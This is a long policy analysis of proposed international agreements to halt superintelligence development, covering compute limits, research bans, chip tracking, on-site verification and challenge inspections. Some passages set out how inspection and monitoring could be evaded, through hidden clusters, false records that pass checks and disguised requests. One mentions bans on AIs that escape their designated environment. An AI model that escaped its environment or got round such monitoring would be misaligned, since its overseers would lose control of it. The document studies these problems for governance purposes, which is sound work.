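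A developer could also use a large old model to write training material for a small new one. Generating the text would be inference, so it would not count towards the new model's total, although MIRI could forbid the technique in supervised runs by leaving it off its list of approved methods. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a stricter rule, which would add the computation used to produce AI-generated data to the new model's total and trace this back through earlier models until a person had made a significant change. This would close the loophole in principle, but an inspector would have to know where the developer got its data.

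MIRI's team would prefer to limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model is too late, since by then somebody could steal it or use it in secret. By contrast, a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. Computation also requires chips, which governments can count and withhold.

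Tests also have weaknesses. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone making a weapon, but that answering them correctly does not prove that a model is dangerous. He proposes tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide good evidence for pausing a project, but only after the model had been built.

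Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules that apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computation passes a certain amount. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a critical commentary, reports that Anthropic has suggested a spending test of $1 billion and wants a capability test to replace the compute threshold as training becomes cheaper. Spending is a reasonable trigger for domestic law because companies keep audited accounts. It would work badly in a treaty between rival governments, because a state could hide an AI project in its military budget more easily than it could hide 100,000 chips.

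Computing power is still the best available trigger for a treaty, mainly because inspectors can check it. But it can show only that a project is large. If someone finds a way to build superintelligence on a few dozen chips, none of these limits will stop them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if a new kind of AI needed far less computing power.

### Exemptions for narrow systems

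A low limit also covers systems that few people would regard as a step towards superintelligence. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so MIRI's draft would forbid a successor of the same size unless the CTB exempted it.

The draft lets the CTB make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe. Exempt projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and their runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be approved unless there was a reason to refuse. The United States or China could veto any exemption. PauseAI's higher limit does not apply to narrow systems, while the compute ban in Miotti's 2023 draft has no exception for them.

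A blanket exemption is simpler, but it would give developers an incentive to describe general systems as narrow. A medical assistant built on a language model may be as capable in programming as in medicine. MIRI's procedure handles such cases better, because CTB staff could examine the code and training data before the run began. But a hospital's research project might be delayed by an unrelated dispute between the United States and China.

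Narrow systems can be dangerous in other ways. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. Exempting narrow systems from a halt treaty would lift only the limits meant to prevent superintelligence, and governments would still need separate rules for biological models.

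## Why do the plans restrict research as well as hardware?

A limit on chips weakens each time someone learns to train the same AI with fewer of them. MIRI's draft therefore also bans the research most likely to make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would have American and Chinese officials interview scientists to check that they have stopped. ControlAI would ban certain kinds of AI system instead of lines of research, and PauseAI asks governments only to consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods.

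### Three ways round a limit on chips

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it here. One is that training methods keep improving, which would in time make even home computers worth inspecting.

Progress also comes in jumps, such as the transformer, and these may give governments no warning that their limits have become too loose. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformer models with 127 models of other designs. They estimated that the transformer cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 46.

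Finally, a different approach to AI might need few specialised chips or none. Scher and colleagues argue that much more efficient methods must be possible, because humans learn from far less data than current models. They are right, but we can't infer from this whether anyone is close to finding such a method.

Chip limits alone would do little to stop algorithmic research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware needed to develop each. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips, and MIRI's draft lets anyone keep sixteen without declaring them. The transformer's inventors used eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Sixteen H100s could repeat all their published experiments in about an hour.

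Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total computation used, including failed experiments, was higher. The computation used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

Using a research discovery may take more chips than making it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the target performance. Governments that control the large clusters can therefore reduce what anyone gains from a secret discovery, even if they cannot prevent the discovery itself.

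### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
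- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The CTB's Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and no state could fund, host, teach or publish it. The article does not specify which activities belong in each class. The division would decide, and could reclassify activities later.

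A list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, supports the ban. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code before the run. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The whitelist is probably the cleverest part of the scheme, because a team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips could still use it on those chips but not in a large monitored data centre.

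Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general abilities, but it is often hard to know beforehand whether it will. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and an official applying Article VIII at the time might well have classed it as an application. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledged that benign and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart.

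The earlier text, *Article VIII* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoided some of these judgments by banning more. It restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The current text covers other kinds of AI only if they seem likely to lead to ASI. This is fairer to researchers but gives much more discretion to the officials who decide which research is covered.

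The commentary says the ban must cover better methods for inference, but the article lists only training and hardware. Scher and colleagues also hope for negligible damage outside AI, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on better ways of making AI chips. The same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips, so the ban could also hold back their development.

### Interviews, jobs and auditors

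Article IX requires each state to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency would also need a secure way to receive reports of accidental discoveries. If a hospital team working on cancer scans found a training method that also greatly improved language models, the team would have to report the method and keep it secret.

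States would not have to trust each other's agencies. The draft suggests three international checks:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government in the room.
- The CTB could monitor where these people work.
- Auditors from the two countries could sit inside high-risk organisations, including former AI developers.

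Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts", and its auditors would have come from an international agency. Under the new text, a Chinese official could work inside an American company, which American counter-intelligence officers would probably oppose.

MIRI thinks the checks are feasible because few people can push the frontier forward.

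| Group | MIRI's estimate |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The drafters based their figure of 5,000 on the contributors named for six models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They raised the total of 2,708 to allow for companies that do not publish such lists.

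Two superpowers could keep track of the 5,000 people who work on today's methods with enormous clusters, but a new kind of AI could come from anyone in the third row of the table, or from a mathematician who isn't in the table at all. The original 5,000 would also retire over a halt of several decades. Paying them to do something else, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994, would have the same limits. Even at a million dollars each, it would cost $5 billion a year, which is small compared with what the industry spends on chips.

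### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) examined how states could check compliance with a research ban. He collected possible methods from arms control, policing, business and AI development, ranked them informally by cost and benefit, and kept 28. He considered three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established developers, and academics working on their own or with little money.

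Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most for detecting secret projects. A treaty could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to the informant's family. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants. Some of his other ideas are much weaker. He suggests lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He also suggests that several employees from different departments sign statements that their organisation is obeying the rules, but accepts that this would not stop a competent cheat.

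Known developers are easier to watch because they can be made to cooperate. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research, so foreign inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. States would first have to be confident that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Suppose methods improve threefold a year today and progress slows in proportion to effort. With 10% of the effort left, the computation needed for a given result would still fall ninefold over twenty years, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits. With 1% left, it would fall by only about a fifth, which a treaty could easily accommodate.

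The paper leaves open which research to ban, and several of its methods need years of development. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, and Barnett's figures suggest that a cluster of that size is enough for a good deal of useful research. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. That danger is greatest for interviews and monitoring of staff, and much smaller for whistleblower schemes.

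### ControlAI's bans on kinds of system

*A Narrow Path* bans types of AI system rather than types of research. It prohibits AIs that improve other AIs, escape their designated environment or have abilities without known limits. A professor could therefore publish a new training method, provided that nobody used it to build a forbidden system. This interferes much less with science, but it lets knowledge accumulate during a halt planned to last 20 years. By the end, building the forbidden systems might take far less computation than at the start.

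The ban on AIs that improve other AIs covers something that MIRI's checks on scientists could miss, but its scope is hard to settle. A broad ban would stop engineers from using a coding assistant on any AI product, which would be very unpopular. A ban only on systems that redesign themselves without human help would still let a company put one person in charge of a thousand AIs doing research.

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty defines an "algorithmic improvement" partly by its result, such as a reduction in the computation, data or time that AI needs. This is a problem because researchers often cannot know whether a method will have such a result until they try it.

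PauseAI's suggestion about publication would be the easiest of these measures to adopt. It would slow the spread of new methods to universities and small companies, but the leading developers could keep improving their methods in private, as they already do.

### When an AI does the research

Interviews and employment records can reveal forbidden research only if people, rather than AI systems, do it. MIRI's drafters thought the models of August 2025 could not help much with such research, so they had inspectors concentrate on new training. They also wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would need to control its use as well as its training.

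Recent evidence suggests that this point has arrived for at least part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested proposed the experiments, and a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The models were compared with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI.

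The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed 40 hours on a chip to reach a given score, the model would typically need about 17. The uncertainty is large, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the human level. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

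Every experiment ran on a single H100. MIRI's draft would allow sixteen in an undeclared cluster, which might be enough to run the AI researcher as well. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, fills about thirteen H100s at one byte per weight, leaving two or three for experiments. Scher estimates that freely available methods are perhaps several months behind the frontier, so a small group might soon be able to run a capable AI researcher without any human experts for officials to interview.

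There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. The problems were quick to check and came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. The quality of the models' final answers has doubled about every 15 months, much more slowly than their efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. On this evidence, AI researchers would be more likely to speed up the steady progress MIRI describes than to produce a breakthrough like the transformer. However, the human experts invented nothing new on these problems either.

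Article VIII would still make such research illegal when AI does it, since states must prevent anyone in their territory from doing it, whatever tools they use. But it would be harder to detect. Employers can report when human researchers change jobs, and researchers can claim asylum, but neither is likely to expose research done by an AI, which can also be copied in minutes. Scher recognises this problem in the 2026 paper, noting that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do research by itself, and only chips after that.

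He suggests several remedies. Data centres could scan everything their models read and write for signs of forbidden research, as many AI companies already do for other misuse. Chips could refuse to run any model that is not on an approved list. Developers could make new models worse at research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. Monitoring computers also raises fewer legal objections than monitoring scientists. But users can disguise forbidden requests, and none of these measures would cover an undeclared cluster running a copied model.

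A treaty signed now would therefore need controls on the use of existing models from the first day. MIRI's draft largely leaves these controls for the CTB to develop. The treaty would probably also need a lower limit on undeclared chips.

### Free speech and the nuclear precedents

The sharpest legal objection comes from a paper that Scher co-wrote. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment to the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, though not a model's weights. Classifying AI research would then be a "classic prior restraint", a government order forbidding publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and to obtain one the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

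The Supreme Court applied this test in 1971, when it refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The draft treaty relies on a different tradition. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this "born secret" rule is lawful.

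Mark and Scher think a court would want hard evidence of the danger. Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas the case against ASI rests on a forecast. University research would have the strongest protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic. A federal court sided with him, but the case set no binding precedent.

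A treaty cannot override the US Constitution, so the parts of Article VIII that forbid teaching and publishing are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If an American court struck them down, the United States would be in breach of the agreement and China would not, since Chinese courts would be very unlikely to do the same. A law against running certain experiments would have a better chance of surviving in court, because American courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. It would also stop much of the dangerous work, since most ideas in machine learning need testing.

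Secrecy has sometimes worked without any law. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. But the physicists were few, they feared the same enemy, and a bomb required huge industrial plants. AI researchers are far more numerous and disagree about the danger, and their basic methods are already in textbooks.

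Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The rules prohibited a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms, but allowed most research to continue. Regulators relaxed them within a few years as the work proved safer than expected. Asilomar is a good precedent for asking scientists to accept narrow, temporary limits, but a weak one for closing the main line of research in a profitable industry for decades.

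Another example in MIRI's draft, the arms-export rules that the United States used until 1996 to restrict encryption, counts against its case for restricting research. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on LessWrong, recounts how opponents printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and how the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. A new training method could spread in the same way. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

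## How would chips and data centres be found and watched?

MIRI's draft would require tracking each new AI chip from the factory, gathering most existing chips into declared buildings, and keeping inspectors there to check how the owners use them. Tracking new chips looks feasible, but finding small existing clusters is much harder. Much of the equipment for checking what a chip is doing does not exist yet.

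### One chip, from factory to scrap

Once the agreement takes effect, its technical body, the CTB, would coordinate the monitoring of AI chips from the moment a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan prints their circuits, through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. Monitoring would also cover plants that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

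Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which for thirteen years let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh the vehicles that came out. A chip is far smaller than a missile and looks like other electronics, so inspectors would also have to work inside the factory. But there are few factories to watch. In a 2025 talk, Scher guessed that about three make all the main processors for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also consider monitoring feasible at this stage in *How to Catch a GPU*, their assessment of eight proposals for AI agreements. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

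Before the chip moved, the buyer's government would have to give the CTB 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The CTB would normally approve sales within the coalition. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both Council members, because a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after that country had left the agreement, whereas a chip lasts only a few years. The Council could also cap yearly chip production, so that states could replace old chips but not stockpile new ones.

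The chip would then go into a declared facility, ideally one that inspectors could reach within 12 hours from an international airport. The buyer would still own the chip and could use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft is unclear about small buyers. Article V lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but Article VI seems to require every new AI chip to go to one, so a university might not be able to take delivery of eight chips.

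A broken chip would still count as working until the CTB certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrap, repair it and install it elsewhere.

### The chips already in the world

Tracking new chips would not account for those that companies have already bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a later figure of 20.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and NVIDIA alone will probably ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Inspectors would therefore have more than twice as much computing power to track after about a year.

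Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to supply that capacity with 5.9 million chips, so the average new chip equals about four H100s. Four of these new chips would reach MIRI's limit for an undeclared cluster. Each generation of chips fits the same capacity into less space, which makes a cluster at the limit harder to find.

Most of the stock has well-known owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owning company and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. A search of permits, company documents and satellite images located 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

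Records of chips are weakest in China, where the United States would most want them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself. Smugglers brought in an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. MIRI's draft suggests paying owners who hand in their chips or move them to monitored sites. This might bring in some smuggled chips, but only if governments promised not to prosecute.

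China's own production is growing too. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of NVIDIA's output. Huawei could make more if it had enough high-bandwidth memory. MIRI suggests starting production monitoring with that memory and the processors. In China, inspectors could not rely on monitoring the memory alone, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably use a slower kind.

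Inspectors would need to be inside Chinese factories from the start, because even a small share of chips escaping monitoring would matter. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 8,800 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes, those chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the most that its draft allows, in under a day and a half.

### Finding what nobody has declared

Article V gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and send the CTB a register. The register must list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States must update it at least every 90 days. Appendix D of the same document allows more time, up to two years for the smallest clusters. A state that took the full two years would breach Article V for about twenty months.

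The appendix starts with the largest sites because they contain most of the chips and could be used to break the rules fastest. On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone removing equipment. Owners would have to report their clusters, and governments would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales records and visit any site that used an unusual amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

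| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by | Can inspectors find it? (Scher and colleagues) | Can inspectors find it? (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easily | Yes; difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Hard below this size | No distinctive outward sign |
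| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging | Not assessed |

Cooling equipment reveals large data centres. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of 2,000 square metres. The equipment for a cluster a tenth as large resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. They warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

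Electricity records are of limited use for finding data centres. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, so someone has to visit the site to see what it is. A cluster drawing 100 kilowatts is hard to pick out because millions of medium-sized commercial customers use about as much.

All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could keep secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that as any treaty's limits were lowered, finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, states would have to search for hidden ones only once. Those chips would wear out within years and the owner could not replace them, although better training methods might make up for some of the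 loss.

Scher and colleagues also want governments to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty begins, and to share what they know voluntarily. But a dishonest government could use the same period to hide chips, so long negotiations would make the first register less trustworthy.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors must still tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Article VII requires continuous checks. If the CTB decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This is a sensible default, since chips can't train AI while they are off. But either Council member can veto a CTB decision, so the United States and China could apparently each block an order to switch off one of their own data centres.

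*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance. One uses features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The others are whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start these three quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues think violators could probably get round the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

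On-site inspectors can count chips, check seals and confirm that a machine is off without any new technology. Nuclear regulators already work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA supplements its inspections with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering questions, so inspectors need instruments to tell which one a running chip is doing.

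One approach is to compare a data centre's power use with the work its operator declares. If the declared jobs should keep the chips busy for six hours, but the meters show ten hours at full load, four hours of work are unaccounted for. Sensors could be added to existing chips, but engineers cannot yet convert power readings into operations with much precision. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which in twelve days could reach the amount of computation at which MIRI's training ban applies.

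Inspectors could instead slow the connections between chips. In large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data and, after every step, exchange the resulting changes to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, an exchange is about 200 gigabytes, which would take nearly half an hour over a connection limited to one gigabit a second. The exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take five years. A 750-word answer would take well under a millisecond to send over the same connection, so people could keep using existing models.

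The equipment for this is fairly ordinary, but Scher says researchers still have to decide how many chips each group should have and how slow the connections between groups should be. In his example, each group has 64 chips. If those were H100s, one group working alone could reach the threshold for banned training in about six months, and the lower threshold for banned post-training in 18 days. Developers are also learning to train with fewer exchanges between groups. Slow connections would make a very large training run impractical, but enforcing MIRI's limits would also require other checks.

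Inspectors would get stronger evidence by repeating part of the work. The operator declares what the chips did and hands over enough information to repeat it. Inspectors then rerun random pieces on computers they trust and check whether the results roughly match. If 1% of the pieces were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That calculation assumes that a false piece always fails the check, but researchers have found that a dishonest operator might prepare false records that pass. The method also covers only the work the operator declared, so inspectors would still need power readings or similar evidence that the chips did nothing else.

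Devices that record the traffic between chips could fill part of this gap. The most thorough kind would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. A conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes a way to record everything that goes into and out of a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. Inspectors would still need other methods to interpret the record.

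Chips that report on themselves would be the most precise option, and PauseAI and MIRI both hope for them. A chip might run only approved control software, sign a record of each job, or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Several manufacturers already sell chips with related security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a hostile government that possessed the chips, because independent researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones on small budgets. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that strong versions would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they saw no sign of significant progress and thought the estimate still held.

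Little money has gone into closing these gaps. One of the leading lines of work, on tamper-resistant devices that would check what chips do, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

Baker and colleagues also address an easier problem than MIRI does. They deal with thousands of chips running for months, whereas MIRI's draft covers clusters of a few dozen. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest point in the system, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if it could keep 5,000 chips elsewhere.

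### What the other two plans specify

PauseAI and ControlAI want many of the same checks but give much less detail. The table shows the measures in *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, beside PauseAI's list from 2024.

| Task | PauseAI | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Chip tracking and factory inspections | A register of chip locations | Tracking from production to destruction |
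| Find hidden chips | Energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers | Satellites, aircraft and power monitoring | Sales records, satellites, interviews and more, with dates for each size of cluster |
| Check use | Site inspections and reports from the chips | Inspectors, reports on use and a means of shutting chips down | Continuous checks; chips go off if these are inadequate |

PauseAI names methods but gives no procedures or deadlines, so its proposals are closer to goals than plans. *Building the Pause Button*, the paper PauseAI recommends, lists no method for finding hidden data centres. A state that already had enough chips could stay outside the paper's tracking system.

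ControlAI's plan has the opposite weakness. It would search for hidden sites from above and keep a register of chips, but according to this comparison it would not inspect chip factories or count their output. Without an independent total to check the register against, inspectors could not tell whether 10,000 chips were missing from it.

### Military computers and company secrets

MIRI's limits depend on a site's computing power, not its purpose, so an intelligence agency's data centre or a nuclear weapons laboratory could fall under the agreement even if it did no AI work. Article VII lets the CTB rely more on automated checks and send fewer foreign visitors to such places. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair. The exception would also make a military base the obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

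Article VII allows limits on numerical precision, which could be a promising compromise for laboratories that run only scientific simulations. Simulations often need long, precise numbers, while AI works well with short ones, so a laboratory might accept chips that could run its simulations but were very slow at AI. This would not help an intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted messages. Both the agency and its rivals would have to trust sealed instruments.

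The register is sensitive because it would tell a rival where to strike. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips together is that other states could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. Generals may see that as a reason to refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by telling each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But both had many weapons at sea, where the other side could not easily find them, while a data centre cannot move.

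Companies worry instead about exposing their most valuable secrets, because inspectors would need a developer's model, data and code to repeat its work. Baker and colleagues propose a sealed room that both sides control. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, so they could trust the result, while the developer would control everything that left the room. Ideally, the inspectors would learn only whether the work complied. Human auditors could investigate more flexibly but might remember what they saw. An AI auditor's memory could be wiped afterwards, though in 2025 it was unclear when AI would be reliable enough for the job.

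### What it would cost

Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty day and night at each site would take about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave. A thousand sites would need 10,000 inspectors, four times the IAEA's staff of about 2,500. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though many did no AI work. MIRI's limit would also cover thousands of smaller clusters, so its draft would require states to move them into fewer buildings.

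Measuring power use accurately might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors a year at NVIDIA's present rate of production. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise. Replacing chips with poor security features would cost far more. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times larger. The US Constitution might also entitle American owners to compensation if the government took their chips.

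Requiring chips to be switched off could be more disruptive than any of these measures. Scher and colleagues expect that early on, chips would need to be either monitored constantly on site or kept off until the monitoring technology matured. They considered destroying the chips, which would be easier to verify, but decided that people would lose too many useful services. If the monitoring technology were still unreliable when the agreement began, governments would have to shut down many of those services anyway or accept checks they knew were weak.

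## What happens when a state cheats, stays out or leaves?

Under MIRI's draft, a state that other members suspected of cheating would have to answer questions, then admit inspectors, then face sanctions. If all that failed, any member could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. A state that left would have to give up its AI chips, and one that never joined could not buy them. PauseAI and ControlAI say much less about enforcement. The worst flaw in MIRI's draft is that the United States and China could each keep inspectors out of their own territory, although either could use force elsewhere without anyone's approval.

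### From a question to an inspection

Suppose Australia suspects that a warehouse in Argentina hides 10,000 undeclared H100s. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, Australia asks Argentina about the warehouse and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. Argentina has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar answer, and Scher and colleagues halved the time because AI projects move quickly.

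If Australia is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Council to step in. The Council can have the technical body (the CTB) collect documents, hold closed technical meetings, or order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Article X also lets Australia request the inspection directly if it has credible information.

Once the Council agrees, Argentina must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. An operator could wipe the disks in that time but could hardly remove 10,000 chips unseen. Owning undeclared chips is itself a violation, so the inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had been used for. They would have to prove this at a declared data centre, where missing records would be a serious problem.

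Argentina and Australia must both approve the inspectors, who come from the CTB's lists. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The cap protects small states from harassment, but it looks low for the United States or China, where hundreds of buildings are large enough to hold a major cluster.

The deadlines are probably short enough for a site with 10,000 H100s. In the six days before inspectors entered, it could do about five times the training that the draft permits, but it would need about 19 months to match the training of xAI's Grok 4. A cluster ten times larger would need only two months. The bigger risk is delay by the Council, because the draft sets no time limit for its decisions.

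| Step | Time limit | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to answer | Nobody's |
| Challenge inspection | 24 hours to give access | The United States and China |
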